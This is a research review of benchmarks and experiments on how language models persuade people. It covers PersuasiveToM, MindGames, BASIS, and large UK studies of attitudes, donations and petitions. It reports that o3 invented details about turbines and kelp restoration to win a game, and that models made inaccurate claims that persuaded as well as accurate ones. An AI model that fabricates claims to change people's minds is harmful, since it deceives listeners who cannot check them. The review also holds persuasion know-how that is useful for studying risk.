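A model can often find the next strategy without thinking about Alice, because the three wrong options are strategies from other turns of the same dialogue. By the last turn of a five-turn dialogue, the persuader has already used all three, so a model that recognises used strategies can eliminate them and be left with the answer. At the second turn, elimination rules out at most one option.

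Suppose the wrong options come at random from the other four turns, no strategy repeats, and a test-taker rules out the strategies already used and guesses among the rest. The expected score is 31% at the second turn, 42% at the third, 63% at the fourth and 100% at the fifth, which averages 59%. The seven other models scored between 58.9% and 65.5%. They may not have used elimination, but scores in that range are not evidence that they considered what the listener wanted. GPT-4o and the students scored higher than elimination alone would allow, so they used some further information. It might have been Alice's wishes or the usual order of a sales talk, in which a compromise tends to come late.

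A model that attends to Alice could lose marks. After Bob praises the rare flowers, Alice replies that she isn't sure they are worth giving up shopping for. The benchmark's correct answer at that point is to mention the garden's history, although the obvious response is to suggest shopping afterwards, as Bob eventually does. When Bob mentions the history, Alice says she still wants to go shopping, and the label for her attitude falls from neutral to unlikely to join. A prediction question rewards choosing what the writer of the dialogue had Bob do next, which may not be what would have worked best.

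A more basic weakness of the judgement question is that it always names the strategy the persuader goes on to use, in a dialogue that ends well for the persuader. In the example, the answer is "effective" for all three strategies, including the mention of the garden's history, which left Alice less willing. If the other dialogues follow the same pattern, a test-taker who approves every strategy would get full marks. In that case, the scores of nearly 98% for both GPT-4o and the students are no evidence that either can tell a good strategy from a bad one. To test this, the question would need to include strategies that failed, with the same listener or a different one.

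Researchers could learn more from the prediction question by deleting the listener's lines and asking it again. If a model's score barely fell, the model must have been relying on the persuader's side of the dialogue or on what usually comes next. Yu and colleagues did not report such a test. They conclude that current models respond mainly to the literal wording and don't perform genuine theory-of-mind reasoning. They also note that their benchmark makes the model an observer. An observer only has to predict what somebody else will do, and doesn't face the consequences of a bad choice.

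### Nine strategies instead of four options

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, relabelled 504 of the PersuasiveToM dialogues with nine fixed strategies, such as logical appeal, personal story and reflection of feelings. A language model proposed the labels, and human annotators who had passed a qualifying test corrected them. The model under test had to choose the persuader's next strategy from all nine, so it could no longer rule out options taken from other turns.

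Scores were much lower, at 22.8% for GPT-5 and 20.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. Random guessing among the nine options would give 11.1%. The most common strategy, expressing a view, accounts for 29.7% of all labels. If the test portion has the same mix, always choosing that strategy would score higher than both models.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro judged the listener's attitude correctly about 72% of the time, against 65.8% for the older GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o-mini did better on the question about the next strategy, with 27.1%. If the strategy question measured how well a model uses its understanding of the listener to make a choice, we would expect the two scores to rise together. The stronger models may have preferred strategies that suited the listener better than those in the dialogue, or they may have been worse at guessing the dialogue writer's habits. Accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation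 is right.

The list of strategies also makes prediction harder. The paper's example of expressing a view is "I think this option is better for you", and its example of enhancing a view is calling something definitely the best choice, given the listener's goals. Many people would struggle to predict which of the two a persuader will use. Persuader messages also have roughly two strategy labels each (about 4,200 labels for 1,963 messages), so a single "next strategy" is often an artificial target.

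Ma and colleagues raised accuracy by giving a model access to earlier dialogues. Their method summarises the current conversation, infers what the listener wants and believes, and retrieves the ten most similar moments from 404 other dialogues. It then combines the model's own probabilities for each strategy with how often persuaders used that strategy at the retrieved moments:

score = 0.3 × (model's probability) + 0.7 × (share among similar past moments)

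With this method, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 21.4% to 39.8%, the best result in the study. The method gives most weight to what persuaders did in similar dialogues, so success on this test seems to depend heavily on knowing what usually comes next. This knowledge isn't necessarily shallow, since the search takes the listener's inferred beliefs into account, and an experienced salesperson may also choose by remembering similar customers. But the salesperson remembers which approaches worked, while the retrieved moments record only which strategy came next in dialogues that a language model had written.

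Ma and colleagues also had six volunteers talk to the systems about topics of their own, and five annotators compared the conversations. The annotators judged the small model with retrieval more persuasive than GPT-5 in 42.8% of comparisons and less persuasive in 26.3%. This suggests the method helps in live conversations as well as recorded ones. But the annotators judged how persuasive the messages seemed, which can differ from how much the volunteers changed their minds. The retrieval system also had a strategy for each turn and an explicit account of the listener's beliefs, so we can't tell from this result which of these made the difference.

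## Choosing what to say from what the listener knows and wants

In PersuasiveToM, a model has to predict another persuader's next move. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the model does the persuading itself, in a game called MindGames. The game tests planning theory of mind, which means finding out what someone knows and wants and using that to plan what to say. The experimenters set what the listener knows and wants, so they can work out which messages should succeed. In their 2026 study, Moore and colleagues ran the game with a newer model and with human listeners.

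### How the game works

A persuader and a listener each send eight messages about three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and has to get the listener to choose a particular proposal. The listener knows only five. It scores each proposal by adding a point for every effect it likes and subtracting one for every effect it dislikes, then chooses the proposal with the highest total.

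One of the game's scenarios is about school meals. The effects in this table are invented but follow the game's rules, and the listener doesn't know the four in italics.

| Proposal | School budget | Student choice | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | raises | *lowers* | lowers |
| B | no effect | *lowers* | *raises* |
| C | no effect | *raises* | raises |

Suppose the listener likes a bigger school budget and animal welfare but dislikes student choice. The experimenters vary these values at random, so a listener may dislike something that most people want. Based on the five facts it knows, the listener gives A and B 0 points each and C 1 point, so it initially chooses C. If it knew all nine facts, it would give A 1 point, B 2 and C 0, and would choose B. The persuader therefore loses if she reveals either nothing or everything.

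She can win by asking the listener what it likes and what it knows about the proposals. It replies that it likes the budget and animal welfare and dislikes student choice, and it lists its five facts. She then tells it that A lowers student choice, which brings A up to 1 point, level with C. The listener keeps its earlier choice in a tie, so she also tells it that C raises student choice. C drops to 0 and the listener switches to A. She has to stop there, because if she also mentions the two facts it is missing about B, it will switch to B and she will have nothing left to say that would win it back.

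A persuader who didn't ask would probably assume that the listener wanted students to have more choice, and would then withhold the two facts she needs to reveal to win the game.

In the HIDDEN condition, the persuader sees only the nine facts and must find out which of them the listener knows and what it values. In the REVEALED condition, she also sees this information, so she can win with a single message.

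Choosing one of three proposals at random would give a success rate of a third, but a persuader who reveals facts at random does much worse. She needs two of the nine facts, two others can spoil the game, and the listener already knows the remaining five. If she names *n* facts at random, possibly repeating herself, her chance of winning is

P(win) = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance that she never names a spoiling fact, and the part in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts then come up. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six facts. The true chance may be slightly higher in some games. The formula assumes she fails if she names either spoiling fact, but in the school meals game one of them alone would only bring B level with A. Moore and colleagues compared persuaders with a baseline of 10% in the first experiment of 2026 and 7.5% in the other two.

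### A program as the listener

In Experiment 1, the listener was a program that answered questions about its knowledge and values truthfully, repeated back any of the nine facts the persuader mentioned, and ignored everything else, including flattery and appeals to experts. Another language model, GPT-4o, sorted the persuader's messages into questions and facts, and a fixed rule determined the listener's choice.

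The persuader was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. Moore and colleagues compared it with 124 people who had played the same game for the 2025 study and received a $1 bonus for each win. The table shows how often each persuader won, with the number of games in brackets. In Experiments 2 and 3, the listeners were people.

| Listener | o3, HIDDEN | o3, REVEALED | People, HIDDEN | People, REVEALED |
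|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Program | 6% (200) | 65% (200) | 29% (202) | 22% (199) |
| 2. People with assigned values | 51% (43) | 66% (35) | 34% (44) | 35% (62) |
| 3. People with their own values | 43% (23) | 94% (18) | 37% (57) | 54% (48) |

In the HIDDEN condition of Experiment 1, o3's 6% did not differ significantly from the 10% baseline (*p* = 0.078, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if chance alone were at work). People did better than o3 in HIDDEN and worse in REVEALED (*p* < 0.001 for both). People's rates in the two conditions did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.071).

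In HIDDEN games, o3 asked 4.7 questions on average and revealed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. The formula gives a persuader who names five facts at random a 7.4% chance of winning, so o3's 6% win rate is close to what it would get by disclosing facts at random.

The order of questions and facts also matters. In one published dialogue, the listener disliked all three attributes that the proposals affected. o3 opened by praising its proposal for raising two of them, and didn't ask about the listener's values until its fourth message. It later revealed all three facts about the remaining attribute at once and claimed that one effect was far larger than the others. The game doesn't model the size of effects, so the listener, which is a program, ignored the claim. A person who won a HIDDEN game first asked what the listener was choosing, and then what it liked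 and disliked.

The 2025 study found the same behaviour in o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, which revealed about 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose from 0% after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, as we would expect if they were learning about the listener. The models' success rates hardly changed with the number of messages. In about an eighth of HIDDEN games, o1-preview revealed so much that it could no longer win, which almost never happened in REVEALED games.

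### Why the gap is evidence about choice

In both conditions, o3 had the same facts, aim, writing ability and knowledge of school meals or AI policy, and its listener followed the same rules. The conditions differed only in whether o3 was told about the listener or had to ask, so that difference must explain the 59-point gap.

o3's 65% in REVEALED is itself good evidence that it can choose. The listener's knowledge and values varied from game to game, so a fixed pitch would rarely have worked, and o3 usually found the right two facts for the listener in front of it. Its 6% in HIDDEN suggests that it did not collect the information that this choice depends on. o3 resembles a bicycle salesman who picks the right speech when the customer's wishes are written on a card, but starts talking before he has asked when there is no card.

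The gap can mislead without the success rates, because a persuader who loses every game also has no gap. People's lack of a gap is therefore weak evidence that they were good at finding things out. They won only 22% of games when the answers were on the screen, so many probably struggled to work out which facts to reveal. Some people never won, while others won every game. Moore and colleagues also reran the REVEALED condition for people later because of an error, so the two human groups played at different times.

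The game also tests which facts a model chooses, not which techniques. Appeals to authority or emotion can't affect the program, so Experiment 1 can't show whether a model would pick the right appeal for a particular person. A later section describes a different test that extends the comparison to techniques.

### People as listeners

In Experiment 2, people replaced the program as the listener. They received assigned values, saw the same partial information, and earned $1 if they chose the proposal that was best for those values. In Experiment 3, participants first answered a survey about how much they wanted each thing to increase or decrease, and their answers became their values. The persuader could also succeed by changing what the listener cared about.

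Against people, o3 no longer failed in HIDDEN. It won 51% of those games in Experiment 2 and 43% in Experiment 3, both far above 7.5%. Human persuaders also won far more than 7.5%, and o3's lead over them in HIDDEN was not statistically significant in either experiment (*p* = 0.10 and 0.58). In REVEALED, o3 did significantly better than human persuaders in both experiments (*p* = 0.005 and 0.013). The difference between o3's results in HIDDEN and REVEALED was not significant in Experiment 2 (*p* = 0.26) but was in Experiment 3 (*p* = 0.005).

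The persuaders' behaviour gives little sign that o3 had started to find out about its listeners. The table shows the average number of questions asked and facts revealed per game.

| Experiment and condition | o3: questions | o3: facts | People: questions | People: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, HIDDEN | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2, REVEALED | 2.2 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 3, HIDDEN | 0.6 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
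| 3, REVEALED | 1.1 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

In both experiments, o3 asked more questions when it already had the answers than when it needed them. A persuader looking for information would do the opposite.

Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen if it had received the same facts as each human listener. In the HIDDEN games of Experiment 2, o3's win rate would have fallen from 51% to 2%, and human persuaders' from 34% to 2%. In the REVEALED games, o3's would have fallen from 66% to 17%, and human persuaders' from 35% to zero. In Experiment 3, with both conditions combined, o3's would have fallen from 66% to 12%, and human persuaders' from 45% to 4%. Most wins against people therefore came from something other than revealing the right facts.

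### What else could have persuaded them

Some listeners may have agreed because doing so left them no worse off. In the school meals game, a listener who learns only that A lowers student choice sees A and C as equally good. The program stays with C, but a person may switch to A to please the persuader.

Listeners could also benefit from switching their choice on trust. With all nine facts, A is worth 1 point to the listener and C is worth 0, so a listener who goes along with the persuader ends up better off without having seen the facts that justify the choice. In Experiment 2, listeners made the same choice as the program in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20%, and a better one, given all the facts, in another 19%. They almost never did worse than the program, so o3's success doesn't seem to come from listeners making mistakes.

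o3 also made things up. In one game about ocean energy, it told a listener that the turbines in its proposal had textured frames that act as artificial reefs, and that 2% of revenue would pay to restore kelp and coral. The game says only whether a proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each thing, so these details can't have come from it. The listener chose o3's proposal. Such details could be persuasive to anyone who can't check them, whatever they know or want.

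Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have succeeded by flooding conversations with information or by repeating familiar arguments about the topic. Their analysis gives little support to the first idea. The number of different facts a persuader revealed did not predict success in either experiment, and in Experiment 2 persuaders with longer messages did worse (*p* = 0.012). But o3's messages were almost three times as long as people's, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of being o3. The analysis also counted only the game's own nine facts, so it is a weak test compared with the experiments on claim density (the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes) in the next section.

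A success rate with people doesn't show which of these explanations is right, or even that o3 failed to adapt. Human persuaders scored close to zero when their conversations were re-scored, although other people had won 29% of HIDDEN games against the program. The re-scored persuaders probably didn't look for the decisive facts because they didn't need them, and the same could be true of o3.

The re-scoring also gives no credit for other ways of adapting to a listener. In one HIDDEN game about school meals, the listener wanted proposal A because it gave students more choice. o3 replied that too many options lead to wasted food and less healthy meals, and the listener eventually accepted B. The argument is familiar, but it answered what the listener had just said. We can't tell whether o3 would have used it on someone who hadn't mentioned choice.

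### Excluded games

In Experiments 2 and 3, Moore and colleagues kept a game only if the listener's first choice, made before any messages, was the one that best fitted the listener's values and information. They did this to keep listeners who understood the task and whose values had been measured correctly. The rule removed 182 of 366 completed games in Experiment 2 and 224 of 370 in Experiment 3.

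A listener who picked one of the three proposals at random would pass this check a third of the time. In Experiment 3, 39% passed, so the values inferred from the survey predicted people's first choices only slightly better than chance. The re-scoring for that experiment relies on the same inferred values, so it is also less reliable.

The pass rates in Experiment 3 also differed widely, at 51% of games with a human persuader and 25% with o3. The persuader can't have caused this, because listeners made their first choice before reading any messages. The two groups of listeners must have differed in some other way, perhaps by chance, since only 79 people took part in the experiment. o3's 94% win rate in REVEALED comes from 17 wins in the 18 games that remained from the original 83.

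When Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back, o3's gap between HIDDEN and REVEALED in Experiment 3 was no longer significant (*p* = 0.13). o3 kept its advantage over people in REVEALED and gained a significant one in HIDDEN (*p* = 0.007). However, some listeners in the restored games probably favoured the persuader's proposal from the start, so their games would count as wins even without persuasion. The contrast between 43% and 94% is therefore not solid, but the finding that o3 can persuade people without being told about them is, because o3 won far more often than 7.5% in HIDDEN under both analyses.

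Experiment 1 doesn't have this problem, because a program always makes the first choice its rule requires. The evidence that o3 fails to gather information comes from that experiment.

### Planning and memory

A HIDDEN game takes more steps than a REVEALED one because the persuader has to decide what to ask, remember the answers, and notice when she knows enough. o3 might lose because it handles long tasks badly, rather than because it doesn't consider what the listener thinks.

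Memory alone is an unlikely explanation. A persuader may have to track up to seventeen pieces of information (the nine facts, the five that the listener knows and the listener's three values), and o3 handled all seventeen well in REVEALED.

The 2025 study tested other explanations by changing the HIDDEN game for o1-preview, which won about 20% of the time in the normal version:

- When the researchers added a hint that the persuader could ask questions, o1-preview did not improve.
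- When they showed it an example of a perfectly played game, it won 60%.
- When they replaced free conversation with a fixed menu of moves, such as asking about values or revealing a fact, it won 80%.

The menu result suggests that o1-preview could plan over several steps and use the answers it got. It mostly lacked the tendency to ask, which is a propensity rather than a capability. But the menu also gives away part of the solution, because the game is partly meant to test whether a player knows to ask. Each version had only 20 games, so the true rate behind the 80% could easily be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

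With each change, models that don't reason at length before answering asked more questions, in some cases in every game, but they didn't win more often. They seem to have been unable to use the answers, which fits with their winning at most 20% of games in REVEALED. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, improved only with the menu.

o3 has not been through these variations in the published results, so its failure may have a different cause. It asked more questions than o1-preview's record would suggest, but often too late for the answers to help.

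### An uncooperative partner

People in conversation usually volunteer relevant information. The program never did, and its stock replies gave the persuader little to respond to. Moore and colleagues accept that this may put language models at a disadvantage, because the models learned from text written by people who cooperate. On this view, o3 relies on hints that the program never gave.

The game gave persuaders some help. Its instructions warned them that the other player could have any preferences and might not know all the facts. When a message contained neither a question nor a fact, the program replied that it would answer questions about what it knew or liked. People faced the same program and won 29% of the time.

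The results with human listeners also fit this objection only partly. People did volunteer information, and o3 won much more often. But its messages in HIDDEN games would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time, and they would have done so more often if o3 had used that information to pick the right facts.

A fault in the program could also have prevented some of the persuaders' wins. When a person checked 74 messages, GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that contained a fact and 3 of the 17 that contained a question, so a persuader could reveal the right fact and have it ignored. Errors like these would affect both conditions and both kinds of persuader, so they may have lowered all the scores but probably can't explain a 59-point gap.

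### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published MindGames results for a model newer than o3. o3 scored lower than o1-preview, with 6% against just under 20% in HIDDEN and 65% against 78% in REVEALED. Two models are too few to show a trend, and several generations of models have followed.

The closest test of a newer model is *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026). A model had to make characters in a simulated building believe certain things by moving objects and sending the characters from room to room. For example, the model could give a character a false belief about where an object was by sending her out of the room before moving it. GPT-5 completed about 80% of 600 such tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than a group of 40 people. On tasks that involved false beliefs, GPT-5 succeeded 79.5% of the time, and Claude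 Sonnet 4.5, the next best model, succeeded 47.5% of the time.

GPT-5 can therefore plan several steps ahead to change what someone believes, so a general weakness in planning is less likely to be an obstacle for newer models. But the characters went wherever the model sent them and never spoke. The model controlled everything they saw and didn't need to ask them anything, which makes the task closer to the REVEALED condition than to HIDDEN.

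*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take a user's beliefs into account without being told to. In each of its 390 cases, the user's request for help rests on a mistake. For example, one user sees an error message, concludes that a software package is missing and asks the model to reinstall it. The package is actually installed, but the program is running in a different environment. The researchers either asked the model directly for a solution or told it to infer the user's beliefs and background first and use them.

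Solutions were usually better with the second instruction, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newest models tested, gained 13 points on average. o1-preview similarly improved when it had a menu. In both cases, a model did better once something prompted it to consider the other person. One of the tested language models assigned the scores, though it agreed well with human experts on a sample of 300 answers. BASIS tests helping rather than persuading, and the model had to infer the user's beliefs from what it was given. Neither study let models ask the other party questions, so we don't know whether newer models would do so in a HIDDEN game.

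## Persuasion scores from experiments on people

In MindGames, the experimenters know which facts should change the listener's choice. Most persuasion experiments on people have no such answer key. They measure how far listeners' views move, and researchers look for the reasons by randomly varying what the persuader does.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

The largest of these experiments share the design of Akbulut and colleagues' study, in which listeners rate their view from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a persuader. The control groups, however, chat about a neutral subject or have no persuasive conversation at all. A computer assigns each person to a group at random, so the groups hold similar views on average at the start. The persuasive effect is

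effect = average final rating of the persuaded group − average final rating of the control group

Researchers usually adjust the estimated effect for the listeners' first ratings, which makes it more precise. The effect is an average over listeners, so an effect of 10 points could mean that everybody moved by 10 points, or that one listener in ten moved from 0 to 100 and the others didn't move.

Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about what the researchers assigned. If they randomly instruct a model to tell stories or cite facts, they can learn which instruction persuades people more. But the instruction to cite facts may also make the messages longer or more confident, and the experiment can't show whether the facts, the length or the confidence persuaded people.

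### Eight instructions compared

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. Six of them named a technique:

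- offer plenty of facts and evidence
- draw out the listener's own views before arguing (deep canvassing)
- tell stories
- point out that other people agree
- connect the issue to the listener's moral values
- argue in the style of a parliamentary debate

A seventh instruction described all six techniques and let the model use any or none of them. The eighth told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

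With the basic instruction, models moved listeners by 8.3 points. The instruction to offer facts raised this to 10.6 points, and no other instruction improved on the basic one by more than 1.4 points. Deep canvassing and the appeal to moral values did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

The models that could choose among the techniques therefore did worse than those told to use facts. This suggests they weren't good at picking the most effective technique. But the average covers some very small models, which may have struggled with a long instruction, and none of the models was newer than spring 2025.

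Information about the listener also helped very little. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model the listener's first rating and written reasons for it, and in later experiments they also used details such as age and party to train the models or select their replies. This raised the effect by 0.43 points on average. In MindGames, by contrast, telling o3 about its listener, which was a program, changed its win rate by 59 points. Either tailoring matters little when facts persuade nearly everyone, or the models tailored their arguments badly. Models without this information could still learn about listeners during the conversation, so the comparison understates the total effect of tailoring.

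### What an extra claim adds

To measure claim density, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. "Unemployment fell last year" would count, for example, but "this policy is unfair" would not. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

Instructions that produced more claims also had larger persuasive effects, by 0.30 points per extra claim. The correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77, but its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99 because the study compared only a small number of instructions. The researchers randomly assigned instructions but not claims, so the 0.30 may include the effects of other differences between the instructions.

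Another part of the study suggests that the number of claims does not fully explain persuasion. The researchers trained two open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this gave no significant gain (0.26 points, *p* = 0.23). They also trained a separate model to predict how far each possible reply would move the listener, given the conversation so far, and pick the best of at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would explain about a third of a point at 0.30 points per claim.

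Picking a reply for its predicted effect thus worked better than copying successful conversations, and most of the gain came from something other than claim density. The selected replies may have suited the particular listener, which would be a form of choice, or shared features that persuade almost anyone, such as a confident tone, or both. The study did not separate these possibilities.

When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. But the instruction to offer facts often reduced accuracy. With that instruction, 62% of claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other instructions.

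The advantage of facts also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people on two American political issues, and found no overall gain from instructing models to use information. Its points measure the share of people who ended up supporting the model's position, so they are not on the same scale as the ratings above. In the second experiment, the instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. An earlier model, GPT-4.1, also did worse with the instruction.

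GPT-5 was most persuasive without instructions on how to persuade. It would have ranked last of the four models in a benchmark that gave them all the information instruction. A score under one instruction therefore shows how well a model carries out that instruction, which may be far below the best it can do.

Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten techniques. Using explicit sources and numbers was almost unrelated to how far a listener moved, while urging the listener to act outside the chat was most strongly related to it. These ratings have the same weakness as the guilt labels in the donation conversations, because a persuader may urge action only once the listener has started to agree.

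### Against expert humans

Until 2025, studies that compared models with human persuaders gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven of them, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The combined *g* was 0.02 in favour of models, a negligible difference (*p* = 0.53).

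The results varied far more between studies than chance would explain, so an average of nearly zero doesn't mean that models and people are equally persuasive in every setting. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message rather than a conversation, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that conversations favoured models after adjusting for the model and the topic, but warned that 12 comparisons are too few for such a detailed analysis.

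*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who had strong reasons to win. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners, who weren't told whether their partner was a person or a model. The first three experiments measured attitudes towards ten British policies, and the table gives the results for four groups of human persuaders.

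| Persuaders | Number | Effect on attitudes | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policy positions to argue, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The models' lead was 4.6 points when all three experiments were pooled and 6.0 points in the debaters' experiment alone.

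In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after spending eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the model, read its instructions and see the response it would have generated at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the models still led by 4.1 points.

The lead disappeared when the researchers shortened and delayed the models' messages. In the first experiment, a debater's message averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, whereas a model's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. Models limited to about 55 words per message, with a delay of 92 seconds, were as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6) and 4.2 points less persuasive than models without the limits.

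### Why more claims might persuade

The unrestricted models made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. Across 13 conditions, including the human groups, claim density accounted for 89% of the variance in average effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that the number of claims matters whether or not they are accurate, though comparing two fits to 13 averages is weak evidence for this on its own. They also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally related to persuasion, and that listeners could barely tell which persuaders had made things up.

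The restriction changed length, speed and claim density together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of claims. Listeners who talked with a restricted model gave ratings about 12 points lower for its arguments and for what they had learned, but they also felt less understood (by 6.8 points) and enjoyed the conversation less (by 6.4 points).

At the earlier figure of 0.30 points per claim, 25 extra claims would add 7.5 points. The actual difference was 4.2 points, even though the unrestricted models were also faster and wrote more. Each extra claim probably adds less once a conversation contains many.

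Claim density also doesn't fully explain the tie between the restricted models and the coached debaters. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which brought them to fewer than five. Yet they matched a model that made about 12. Each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose claims that answered what the listener had said.

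Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might move the listener a little. Listeners might treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. Or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about.

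The last explanation is that a persuader who can say enough doesn't need to choose between arguments. A third bicycle salesperson might quickly tell every customer about upkeep, speed, price and comfort. She would sell to customers who want speed and to those who want low upkeep, without asking what they want. Her success resembles that of an attacker who gets 25 tries at each request. The owner could test whether she can also choose the right argument by allowing her one sentence per customer.

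The restricted models came closer to this test, but 12 claims are still enough for several different arguments. The researchers also kept the instruction to offer facts, so nothing prompted the models to try another approach.

### Who chose the technique

In the three experiments on attitudes, the researchers told every model to persuade with information, because earlier research had found this most effective. The human persuaders were not told this. For 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts.

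The researchers changed technique for the fourth experiment, on donations. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what individual donations achieve in practice, an approach that had worked in an earlier study of political action. They compared the model with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

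Compared with a neutral conversation, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence of the £1 and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. This is strong evidence that a model can use a given technique better than experienced professionals, at least in typed conversation with strangers. But the researchers, who had data from previous experiments, chose one technique for attitudes and another for donations, so the model never had to choose the right one itself.

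The models did choose which facts to use and how to answer each message. An experiment could test whether a model also chooses its technique to suit the goal by giving one model both goals, with no advice on technique, and checking whether its approach changed. The experiment would also need to compare the model's results with those of each fixed technique, since a model might change its approach without improving it.

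### Whether a simple technique is enough

A risk assessor may think that none of this matters, because a stock argument that works does as much harm as a tailored one. A persuasive model can also be cheap to build. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made a model with 8 billion parameters as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o by adding the system that picks replies. In the experiments against experts, the models were more persuasive on all ten issues and in 45 of 49 groups of listeners. On this view, a benchmark should report how much people's opinions changed, and investigating how the model changed them would only delay a warning.

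This is a good reason to measure outcomes, and a high score shows that a technique works on the outcome measured. But the objection holds only if a change on a rating scale predicts the outcomes that make persuasion dangerous, such as votes, purchases and donations.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this assumption with 14,779 people in the UK. Models tried to get them to put their names and email addresses on real petitions about subjects such as nuclear disarmament and farm animals. The models could change actions as well as ratings. People who had talked with a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

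The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight techniques in the second. These figures are imprecise because there were so few conditions, and the 0.05 result would be compatible even with a true correlation of 0.5.

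In the first experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But it raised signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for other instructions. In the second experiment, the same instruction raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight instructions. How much listeners said they had learned predicted changes in attitude (*r* = 0.87 in the first experiment) but not signing (*r* = −0.15).

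One reason may be that attitudes and signing changed in different people. Attitudes moved mostly among listeners who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already had. Facts can persuade people who doubt the petition, but supporters who haven't signed may need prompting to act rather than more facts.

So the defence of outcome scores holds only for the outcome, listeners and setting tested. Giving people a lot of information is dangerous if the concern is changed opinions, and it still raised signing by 16 points. But a developer who used attitude scores to decide which model or instruction posed the greatest risk of changing behaviour could pick the wrong one. The donation experiment doesn't contradict this, because its information was about what a gift achieves rather than about the issue, and the researchers had chosen it for its effect on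 action.

The most effective approach to petitions was an instruction that described the other seven techniques and let the model use any of them. It raised signing by 23.7 points, compared with 21.2 for the best single technique, which helped people plan when and how they would act. The similar instruction in the 2025 study had changed attitudes less than facts did. With about 1,000 people per technique, the 2.5-point lead on petitions could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the model chose techniques well.

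Listeners also reported that these conversations had nearly all the effects on them that the separate techniques were meant to have. This pattern would appear if the model used several techniques on everyone, and it might also appear if the model used different techniques on different people. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues could help tell these explanations apart by checking whether the techniques in each conversation varied with the listener's earlier support for the petition.

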